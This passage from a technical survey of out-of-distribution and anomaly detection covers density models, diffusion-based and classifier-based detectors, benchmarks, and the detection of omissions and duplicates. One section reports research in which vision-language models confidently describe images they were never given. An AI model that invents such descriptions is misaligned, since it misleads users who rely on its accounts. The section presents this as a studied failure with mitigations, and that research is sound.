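| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 5.50 | −2.04 |
| House numbers | 2.39 | 3.50 | −1.11 |
| Constant colour | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

With these sizes, the correction puts the three kinds of image in the right order. The correction did less well in more recent tests. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared 13 detectors, including their own, on 12 pairs of datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.584, the compression correction 0.576 and a typicality test 0.701. They list the correction among methods based on diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model than Glow, so it may still help with the models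 it was designed for.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on how one describes the inputs.

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to be any length from 1 to 3 cm. The probability density over side length is 1/2 for every tile. A tile with side s has area s², and its density over area is 1/(4s), because a small change in side length changes the area of a large tile more. This density falls from 0.25 for the smallest tiles to 0.083 for the largest. A density threshold on area therefore flags the largest tiles first, while a threshold on side length does not distinguish them from the others.

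In general, if z = f(x) is a reversible change of description, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

With a suitable f, the density becomes the same everywhere. In one dimension, let f be the cumulative distribution function F, so that F(x) is the probability of a value below x. The derivative of F is the density p_X itself, so

p_Z(z) = p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1.

Under the standard normal distribution, the density at 0 is about 3,000 times the density at 4. If each point is replaced by its cumulative probability, these two points become 0.5 and 0.99997, and both have density 1.

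The same construction works for images. It replaces the first coordinate by its cumulative probability, the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries:

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}) = p(x).

Dividing p(x) by this determinant again gives 1 everywhere, so a density threshold can no longer distinguish between inputs. The typicality test also fails, because the log density is 0 everywhere and the entropy is 0, so every input passes. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to build coordinates in which the density follows any chosen ranking, including the reverse of the original.

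Such coordinates are contrived, but researchers already feed detectors different descriptions of the same images, such as raw pixels or features from another network, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that they rarely justify the choice. A reversible change of description loses no information, so it shouldn't change whether a blank frame counts as an anomaly. Their result still allows a density threshold to work well in suitable coordinates, but it means that someone has to choose those coordinates and can't identify them from the density alone.

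Probabilities, unlike densities, do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but they don't determine which inputs are anomalous either. Le Lan and Dinh note that a distribution can be divided into a normal 95% and an anomalous 5% in infinitely many ways. For example, under the standard normal distribution, values beyond ±1.96 and values within 0.063 of zero each occur 5% of the time.

### Comparing two densities

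If the density of OOD inputs were known, Bayes' rule would give the odds that an input x is OOD:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)].

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Li and colleagues argue that a model of the ID data alone supplies only one of the two densities and so answers the wrong question. They make the same criticism of detectors that rely on a classifier.

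Their example has one dimension. ID data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow N(2,1). A detector with the true ID density ranks values by their distance from 0. Let X be a random ID value and Y a random OOD value. The AUROC is the chance that |Y| > |X|, which holds when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both are normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). So

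AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so a detector that uses the ratio ranks values by x, with larger values more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is the chance that an OOD value Y is greater than an ID value X, which is 0.921. A detector that uses the true ID density does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though 2 is about 7 times as likely under the OOD distribution and −2 is about 400 times as likely under the ID one.

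Li and colleagues then let the detector use a wrong model of the ID data, N(μ,1). The model fits best at μ = 0, but its AUROC keeps rising as μ moves towards minus infinity and the fit gets worse. The last column of the table adds a case they don't discuss, with the OOD data on the other side.

| Mean μ of the model | AUROC if OOD data follow N(2,1) | AUROC if OOD data follow N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
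| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The wrong models do better only if the OOD data lie where their errors help. The correct model does equally well on both sides, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where the OOD inputs will come from. Bishop's rule in effect also makes an assumption about where OOD inputs lie. If p(x | OOD) is the same everywhere in the chosen coordinates, ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low ID density.

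Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They took ImageNet-1K features from a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fitted one normal distribution per class, estimating the means and covariances from the data. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. They gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. The density of ID data fell at every step, while the AUROC for photographs of unfamiliar classes rose. They also trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood improved. These results show that a better fit can make detection worse, although they come from only a few combinations of model and data.

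A density model may also learn differences that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns the frequency of every breed, a typical dog can look 100 times more unusual than a typical cat because the dogs are divided among more breeds. A model with only two categories, dog and cat, would be better for a user who wants to flag other animals. A model can't learn from the training data how coarse the categories should be.

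### Detectors based on diffusion models

Much recent work on generative models uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the network learns to recover each image x from αx + βε, a mixture of the image and random noise ε. To test a new image, a detector can add noise to it, have the network remove the noise, and measure how far the result is from the original. As with an autoencoder, this reconstruction error should be larger for unfamiliar images.

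In practice the network may also restore unfamiliar images well. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, using a score based on its training loss. The score detected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures, which the network often restored accurately although it had never trained on them. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports better results from reconstruction error after a single denoising step, which matched or beat earlier methods on three anomaly benchmarks. But those benchmarks contain network records and medical measurements instead of images, so the result doesn't contradict the failure on textures.

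Javid and colleagues explain how OOD inputs can have a lower reconstruction error than ID inputs. For an ideal denoiser, they prove that

average OOD error − average ID error = (V_OOD − V_ID) + M.

V is the average error left by the best possible denoiser for each kind of data, and M is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD data. M is never negative, but if the OOD inputs are easy enough to denoise, V_OOD − V_ID is negative enough to outweigh it. The detector then ranks OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID inputs.

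Their illustration places ID data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. A one-dimensional version has ID values of −1 and 1, equally common, and an OOD value of 0. The detector adds normal noise with standard deviation β to a value x, and the best ID denoiser turns the result r into tanh(r/β²). When the noise is weak, the denoiser moves r close to −1 or 1. When the noise is strong, r contains little information about which ID value it came from, so the denoiser outputs something near 0, which is the OOD value.

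| Noise level β | Average squared error, OOD | Average squared error, ID | Average remaining variance, OOD | Average remaining variance, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.899 |

At β = 3, V_OOD is 0, V_ID is 0.899 and M is 0.092, so the OOD error is lower by 0.807. The last two columns instead give the variance of the clean value that the ID model infers from r. This variance is higher for OOD inputs at both noise levels, and Javid and colleagues prove that the same holds in their two-sheet example at every noise level between pure noise and no noise. But the difference is tiny when the noise is strong, and they measure it only at low and intermediate noise levels.

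Several detectors use this remaining uncertainty. A known identity links it to how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. *EigenScore* (2025) adds up the largest components of the variance across noise levels. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines a measure of the model's sensitivity with the size of the correction it makes. In the simplest case, this takes one pass through the network and one derivative calculation. Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, adds reconstruction error to the sensitivity of features inside the network. It nudges the noised image in 32 random directions, measures how much the features change, and keeps the three strongest components of the response.

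DUO needs no OOD images, but it uses rotated and flipped ID images as stand-ins to choose which layer of the network to measure. The researchers pick the layer that best separates these altered images from the originals. The detector's sensitivity therefore depends partly on the assumption that a layer that responds to rotations will also respond to unfamiliar content.

In Javid and colleagues' comparison, DUO had the highest average AUROC, at 0.897, compared with 0.838 for *EigenScore*, 0.817 for a detector based on reconstruction error and 0.756 for Barkley's method. DUO was also about 30 times faster than *EigenScore*, taking 0.28 seconds per image. But scores varied widely between pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and celebrity faces as OOD data, DUO scored 0.544, little better than guessing. Another detector, DiffPath, scored 0.887 on that pair, but only 0.328 with house numbers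 as ID data and faces as OOD data.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace part of the problem to the use of a single score. They prove that if many different inputs share the same scores, at least two other distributions produce exactly the same scores as the ID data. For example, suppose the ID data come from N(0,1) and the score is the distance from 0. Making every value positive gives a different distribution with the same scores, and making every value negative gives another. The detector flags all three equally often, so it can't tell them apart.

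Jaziri and colleagues' own method, DISC, compares images with their denoised versions at many noise levels, using several measures of similarity. With a model trained on pictures of butterflies, a measure of structure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones. A measure of perceptual similarity responded more to images from a different dataset. They report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors and can also identify the type of shift, which would let a user discard corrupted images but keep new classes for training. Their proof still applies to a detector that uses several scores, provided that different inputs can match on every score. Adding measures therefore reduces the number of shifts a detector misses, but some will usually remain.

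## Missing and duplicated inputs

A density model that scores inputs one at a time cannot detect missing or duplicated inputs, because that requires comparing inputs with each other or with a record of what should be present. For example, a heart rate of 72 is ordinary, but it may be a copy of the previous patient's reading. A patient's file may also omit a serious allergy even though every entry in it is typical.

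### Gaps and omissions

An explicit gap is an empty place in a record, such as a blank postcode field. A program can find it with a simple rule, but the rule has to specify which fields are required, because a blank second line of an address is usually correct.

A disguised gap is a missing value recorded as one that looks real. A clerk may type 999 when someone's age is unknown, and a faulty sensor may report 0. A check for impossible values catches an age of 999, but not a temperature of 0°C in January. Comparing records sometimes reveals the gap. If a company has 10,000 customers born over a period of 60 years, there are about 21,900 possible birth dates, so most dates should have one customer or none. If 300 customers have the birth date 1 January 1970, the software probably fills in that date by default. But one of these records alone doesn't show whether its date is real.

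An omission leaves no blank space. A list of the EU's member states without Malta is still a well-formed list, and only someone who knows the members, or how many there are, can tell that one is missing. Sometimes the rest of the input reveals the omission. The sequence 117, 125, 129, 133 rises by 8 and then by 4 each time, which suggests that 121 is missing. If the last number were missing instead, every step would be 4 and nothing in the sequence would reveal the omission.

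### Finding what is missing from a text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find omissions when given the original text. Each model received a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and had to list exactly the missing ones. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and changes to software code. They averaged only about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a simple program could solve them by comparing the two versions in order.

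The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall. If a copy lacks ten lines and a model lists eight of them plus four others, its precision is 8/12, its recall is 8/10, and its F1 is 2 × 8/(12 + 10), or about 73%. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code. No model scored above 40% on code.

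Finding additions was much easier. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tried scored close to 99.5%. The same models did far worse on missing lines:

| Model | F1 on poems with missing lines | F1 with each gap marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 50.4% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets these models draw on other positions in a text. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a missing line leaves no position in the copy to attend to. They tested this by putting a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, and the last column shows the resulting scores. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also reveal where the gaps are and how many there are, which would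 make the task easier for any reader.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still listed the same top four models in June 2026, so the benchmark's scores don't measure how well current models do.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models check medical notes that other AI systems write from recorded consultations. The study used 500 pairs of notes that differed only by a single error in one of them, and the checking model also received the consultation transcript. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the model scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

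Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers didn't produce usable detection. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. A single-prompt version of this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The original checks failed even though they also had the transcript. They asked whether anything was missing instead of checking the note for each fact.

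Both methods that used this procedure failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination finding may be missing from the examination section but appear in the conclusions. A detector therefore has to check whether a fact appears where it belongs, not just whether it appears in the note. Such repetition is common. Of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in the correct notes, 32% appeared in more than one place.

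### Questions about images that nobody supplied

When an image fails to upload, ordinary software can detect that no file is attached, but models that answer questions about images often don't report the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models without any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

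A mirage can be correct. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when given the questions without the images. GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, though they did not examine its internal workings. *Mirage Probes* (2026) did, and reports that mirages have a recoverable trace inside the model. Some of the information needed to detect a mirage may therefore be present in the model even when it is absent from the answer.

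Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the answer. The standard training loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues prove that

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The more predictable the answers are, the less training favours a model that uses the image.

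The loss also depends only on inputs in the training data. If every training question comes with the right image, training never rewards the model for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image that most often goes with such a question. This is an assumption, but it fits Asadi and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from non-existent medical images leaned heavily towards disease, since datasets tend to contain images that show something noteworthy.

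To reduce mirages, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with all-black images or the wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response. They also varied which of these examples Qwen2.5-VL-7B received. The table shows the share of mirages for each kind of faulty image, and the share of valid images for which the model wrongly refused to answer.

| Extra training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image, no answer |
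|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All of these | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

More training on valid images made the model worse at noticing faults. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but barely reduced them on wrong images. This resembles the strong version of the claim about prior exposure, that a system recognises only the kinds of anomaly it has met before. But training on wrong images also cut mirages on blank images to 22%, compared with 100% after training on valid images alone, so some of the learning carried over to a fault absent from the extra training. Even when the researchers left out all examples from one field, such as chest X-rays, the model produced fewer mirages in that field than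 before training.

SigLIP, a separate network that measures how well an image matches a text, can block an answer when the image doesn't fit the question, so the model doesn't need retraining. With a suitable threshold, it left mirages on 6.0% of faulty inputs, the same as Ahmed and colleagues' full method, and blocked answers for slightly fewer valid images (26% against 29%). However, it can't improve the model's answers, and accuracy on valid images was 38%, compared with 45% for the trained model. An automated judge produced these figures, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overstates mirage rates.

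### Finding exact copies

A program can find exact duplicates without any training. A hash function turns an item of any length into a short fingerprint, and identical items always get the same one. The program stores the fingerprints of earlier items in a table and checks each new item's fingerprint against them. With 256-bit fingerprints, two different items are so unlikely to match by accident that the program can treat any match as a duplicate.

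The program does need to keep the fingerprints of earlier items. If it deletes them after a day, it will miss a payment order that someone sends again a week later. It also finds only exact copies, because changing one pixel of a photograph changes its fingerprint entirely. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

A Bloom filter reduces the memory needed to detect duplicates. It starts with m bits, all set to 0, and uses k hash functions that each map an item to one of the bits. To store an item, the filter sets that item's k bits to 1. To check an incoming item, it reads that item's k bits. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely new. If all are 1, the item is probably a duplicate, although other items may have set those bits.

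After n items, a given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is about e^(−kn/m). So the chance of wrongly flagging a new item is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With ten bits per stored item and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter's false-positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷, or about 0.8%. A million items take up 1.25 megabytes, compared with 32 megabytes for a million 256-bit fingerprints. The filter never misses an exact copy of a stored item, but it can't show which earlier item was the original.

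### Can a network learn what "identical" means?

Hashing works for any items because a programmer supplied the test for identity. A network that has to learn the test from examples may not be able to apply it to new items. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) illustrates this with two-letter words. People who learn that AA, GG and LL are good words and that AG and LM are bad ones immediately judge YY good and YZ bad. The paper proves that many networks can't make this distinction if Y and Z are absent from the training data.

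Let D be the training data and L(D, w) the rating that the trained network gives to a word w. Let τ be a change that swaps Y and Z when they are the second letter and leaves everything else alone, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The proof needs two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. The swap leaves the training data unchanged, which is true because they contain no Y or Z.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Making the swap in both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged.

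It follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The network therefore gives YY and YZ the same rating, and at least one of the ratings must be wrong.

The second condition depends on how the designer encodes letters as numbers. In one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere, so a two-letter word is a list of 52. The places for Y and Z as second letters hold 0 in every training word. In standard training, an example changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so these examples never change the weights for those two places. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method penalises large weights. When the starting weights are random, the theorem shows that the ratings of YY and YZ have the same probability distribution. A particular network may rate YY above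 YZ by chance, but it is equally likely to do the opposite.

Under standard assumptions about training, the same result holds for any encoding in which the letters' lists are perpendicular and have length 1. It may not hold when letters share active places. Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested an encoding that puts three 1s at random among each letter's 26 places. Some of Y's active places are then also active for letters in the training data, so training adjusts the weights for those places.

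The researchers trained networks on the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With one-hot and random perpendicular encodings, the ratings of new words showed no discernible pattern, although most networks had learned the training words almost perfectly. With encodings that shared places, YY and ZZ received higher average ratings than YZ and ZY. The difference was smaller for networks that read the letters one after the other.

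So a network may need earlier data that resemble the parts of a new input before it can tell whether those parts match. The theorem doesn't cover a network whose earlier training included Y and Z, because the swap would then usually change the training data. A designer can also avoid the problem by making the comparison for the network and giving it the number of positions where the two letters' encodings differ. With one-hot encoding, this number is 0 for both AA and YY and 2 for both AG and YZ, so what the network learns from the old letters applies to the new ones.

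### Anomalies that hide one another

Duplicates can also hide other anomalies. Suppose a detector scores each value by its average distance to its two nearest neighbours. In the earlier batch of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the value 10 stands out with a score of 6.5. If a recording error adds two more copies of 10, each copy's nearest neighbours are the other two, at a distance of zero. All three now score 0, which makes them look like the most normal values in the batch.

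Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, measured this effect, known as anomaly masking, as part of a comparison of 30 anomaly detectors on 57 datasets. They duplicated the anomalies in both the training and test data, up to six times. At six times, the median change in AUROC was:

| Use of labels in training | Median change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | −16.43% |
| Designed for partly labelled data | −0.05% |
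| Fully supervised | +0.13% |

Han and colleagues explain that detectors without labels often rely on anomalies being a small minority, and duplication weakens that assumption. Detectors with labels can still identify anomalies, however common they are. Earlier exposure to anomalies can therefore make a detector worse if they are unlabelled. Removing exact copies first would solve the problem in the example above, but near-copies would still make one another look normal.

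### Comparing each batch with earlier ones

Many organisations receive data in regular batches, such as a shop's daily sales file. Some faults are group anomalies. For example, if one branch fails to send its sales, every remaining row may still be correct. In 2021, Redyuk and colleagues proposed an automatic check that compares each new batch with earlier ones.

A simple version of such a check calculates a few statistics for each batch and flags a new batch if any of them is far from its usual value. In an invented example, the daily file has averaged 10,000 rows over the past month, with a standard deviation of 200. On average, 1.5% of its postcodes have been blank, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and at least 99.8% of its rows have been distinct.

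| New batch | Rows | Blank postcodes | Distinct rows | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch missing | 7,900 | 1.5% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Postcode field broken | 10,100 | 9.0% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Every row loaded twice | 20,100 | 1.5% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Yesterday's file sent again | 10,050 | 1.4% | 99.9% | No |

The program flags the first three batches without any earlier examples of these faults. The missing branch, for instance, puts the number of rows 10.5 standard deviations below average. But the program accepts the repeated file, because an exact copy of a normal batch has normal statistics. Comparing each file with a stored fingerprint of the previous day's file would catch the copy, but not the other three faults.

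The check also depends on which earlier batches it uses. A very quiet Christmas Day would cause a false alarm unless the program compared it with previous Christmases. If nobody fixes the postcode field and the program keeps adding the faulty batches to its history, 9% will eventually become the usual value. The alarms will then stop, as they do in Frank's circuit with a moving baseline, and the program may raise a new one when someone fixes the field.

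## Detectors built on a trained classifier

Many people who need an OOD detector already have a trained classifier, and a post-hoc detector can use it without retraining. The detector compares the logits or features that the network computes for an input with those that ID inputs usually produce. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to OOD detection. The approach relies on prior exposure to labelled normal data, since the network learned its features by sorting ID inputs into classes.

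### Confidence scores

Let ℓ₁ to ℓ_K be the logits for K classes. Three common scores use nothing else:

- maximum softmax probability: maxₖ exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)
- maximum logit: maxₖ ℓₖ
- energy score: log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

For each score, a low value suggests an OOD input. The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, depends only on the differences between logits, so it stays the same if every logit falls by the same amount. The other two scores also depend on the overall level of the logits.

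Suppose the last layer of the cat-and-dog classifier receives only three features. The first responds to cat-like faces, the second to dog-like faces and the third to large smooth surfaces. The cat logit equals the first feature and the dog logit equals the second. The third feature has no weight in either logit, because it doesn't help to separate cats from dogs. A typical cat picture has the feature values (4, 1, 0), and a picture of an aeroplane has (3, 0, 2).

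The aeroplane's logits are 3 and 0, so its maximum softmax probability is e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 20.1/21.1, or 0.95. The typical cat's logits of 4 and 1 also give 0.95, so the two pictures get the same score. Their energy scores differ, at log 21.1 = 3.05 for the aeroplane and 4.05 for the cat. But if each feature of ordinary cats and dogs has a variance of 1 around its class average, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of them is about 2.6, so the detector still accepts the aeroplane.

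*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit, while OOD inputs tend to have higher logits for the remaining classes. In the energy score, a high logit for any class counts as evidence that the input is ID, so those remaining logits can make an OOD input look more like an ID one.

An ensemble adds another signal, which is disagreement between separately trained networks. If p is one network's list of class probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

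H(average of p) = average of H(p) + disagreement.

The disagreement term represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which network is right given limited data. The average of H(p) represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Suppose one network gives a picture a 95% probability of being a cat and another gives it 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement. If both networks had given 50%, the entropy of the average would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement.

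### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector works with the features z instead of the logits. It calculates the average features μₖ of each training class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all the classes. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by how much ID features vary along it:

D² = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

A high value suggests an OOD input. In the example, let the average dog have the features (1, 4, 0), and let the features vary independently within each class, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The aeroplane's squared distance from the average cat is

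(3 − 4)²/1 + (0 − 1)²/1 + (2 − 0)²/0.25 = 1 + 1 + 16 = 18.

The aeroplane's squared distance from the average dog is 36, so its score is 18. If the features follow normal distributions, about 95% of cats and dogs score below 7.8, so the detector flags the aeroplane. Most of the distance comes from the third feature, which does not affect the logits.

| Picture | Features | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
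|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (4, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 4.0 | 4.05 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | (3, 0, 2) | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 18 |
| Cat and dog together | (4, 4, 0) | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.69 | 9 |
| Blank frame | (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 17 |
| Fox | (1.2, 3.8, 0) | 0.93 | 3.8 | 3.87 | 0.08 |

Every score flags the blank frame as unusual, although neither the classifier nor the detector has received one before. No score flags the fox, whose features are almost the same as a typical dog's. The picture of a cat and a dog together could easily come from the same source as the training data, but its maximum softmax probability is as low as the blank frame's.

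A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of many training inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest of them. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but plain distance ignores how much each feature normally varies. By this measure, the aeroplane is √6 ≈ 2.45 from the average cat and the picture with both animals is 3 away, which reverses their Mahalanobis ranking.

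### Combining and clipping signals

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two approaches. It finds the main directions in which ID features vary and takes the part r of an input's features that lies outside them. It then treats α‖r‖ as the logit of an imaginary extra class, where α is a constant that puts this logit on the same scale as the real ones. The extra class's softmax probability rises with

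α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ),

which is the size of the leftover part minus the energy score. In the example, r is the third feature and α is about 10. The aeroplane scores 10 × 2 − 3.05 = 16.95, the typical cat −4.05 and the fox −3.87.

ReAct limits the influence of extreme features by clipping every feature at a threshold before computing the logits. Suppose a cat logit is the sum of five features. An ordinary cat has a value of 1 for each feature, giving a logit of 5, while patterned cloth has one feature at 6 and the rest at 0, giving 6. With a clipping threshold of 1.5, the cat's logit stays at 5 and the cloth's falls to 1.5. ReAct therefore depends on OOD inputs producing isolated spikes. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) found such spikes in a convolutional network but no clear difference in a vision transformer, a type of network that processes images with attention.

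Their own method, CORE, removes the part of the features that lies along the weights of the predicted class. The remainder tends to point in a characteristic direction for each class of ID data. CORE measures the cosine of the angle between an input's remainder and that direction, standardises the result and adds it to the standardised energy score. The cosine is 0 for the aeroplane and 1 for both the typical cat and the fox.

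### Results on benchmarks

Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE with 16 other post-hoc detectors on five networks, each with eight OOD datasets. The table shows the average AUROC of six of those detectors. MDS++ applies the Mahalanobis method after scaling every input's features to the same length.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
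|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| MDS++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |

Confidence scores perform more consistently across networks than distances do. Nearest-neighbour distance beat all three confidence scores on CIFAR-100 but did worse than guessing on ViT, one of the two transformers. Yang, Kim and Bahk point to a known problem with distances in many dimensions, where a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of a very large share of inputs. OOD inputs can then look close to ID data. CORE had the highest average AUROC, at 0.849, and came first on three of the five networks, though its inventors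 ran the tests.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used the *OpenOOD* benchmark to test 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. SCALE, which prunes and rescales features much as ReAct clips them, had the best average rank, at only 5.15 out of 21. No detector was best throughout, partly because the results depended on each network's training.

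A detector with an AUROC of about 0.8 can still miss many OOD inputs. In Yang, Kim and Bahk's tests, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID inputs, the maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted 71% of OOD inputs on average, and the energy score accepted 66%. Li and colleagues found similar rates of wrongly accepted inputs (FPR95) for 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested with three OOD datasets. The average was 66.5% for maximum softmax and over 60% for each of maximum logit, energy and entropy. The rates varied a lot, and maximum softmax accepted 83% of unfamiliar objects with ResNet-18 but 48% of textures with a much larger network.

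### Uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that such errors follow from what the detectors measure. A confidence score shows whether the label is uncertain, and a distance shows whether the features are far from the training features, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different source. They conclude that better formulas can't remove the errors as long as the detector relies on a classifier trained only on ID classes.

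An ID input can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, like the picture of a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and found that the networks were more uncertain about them than about other ID images. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes absent from ImageNet-1K, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

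A classifier can also give an OOD input a confident label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. For ImageNet networks, confidence scores were about as good as guessing at detecting that photographs of striped textures were OOD. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when new classes close to the training classes get confident labels.

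Li and colleagues' test on text is less persuasive. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, as OOD data. Four confidence scores accepted at least 95% of it, which they counted as errors. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so under the majority convention this is covariate shift and the detectors were right to accept it.

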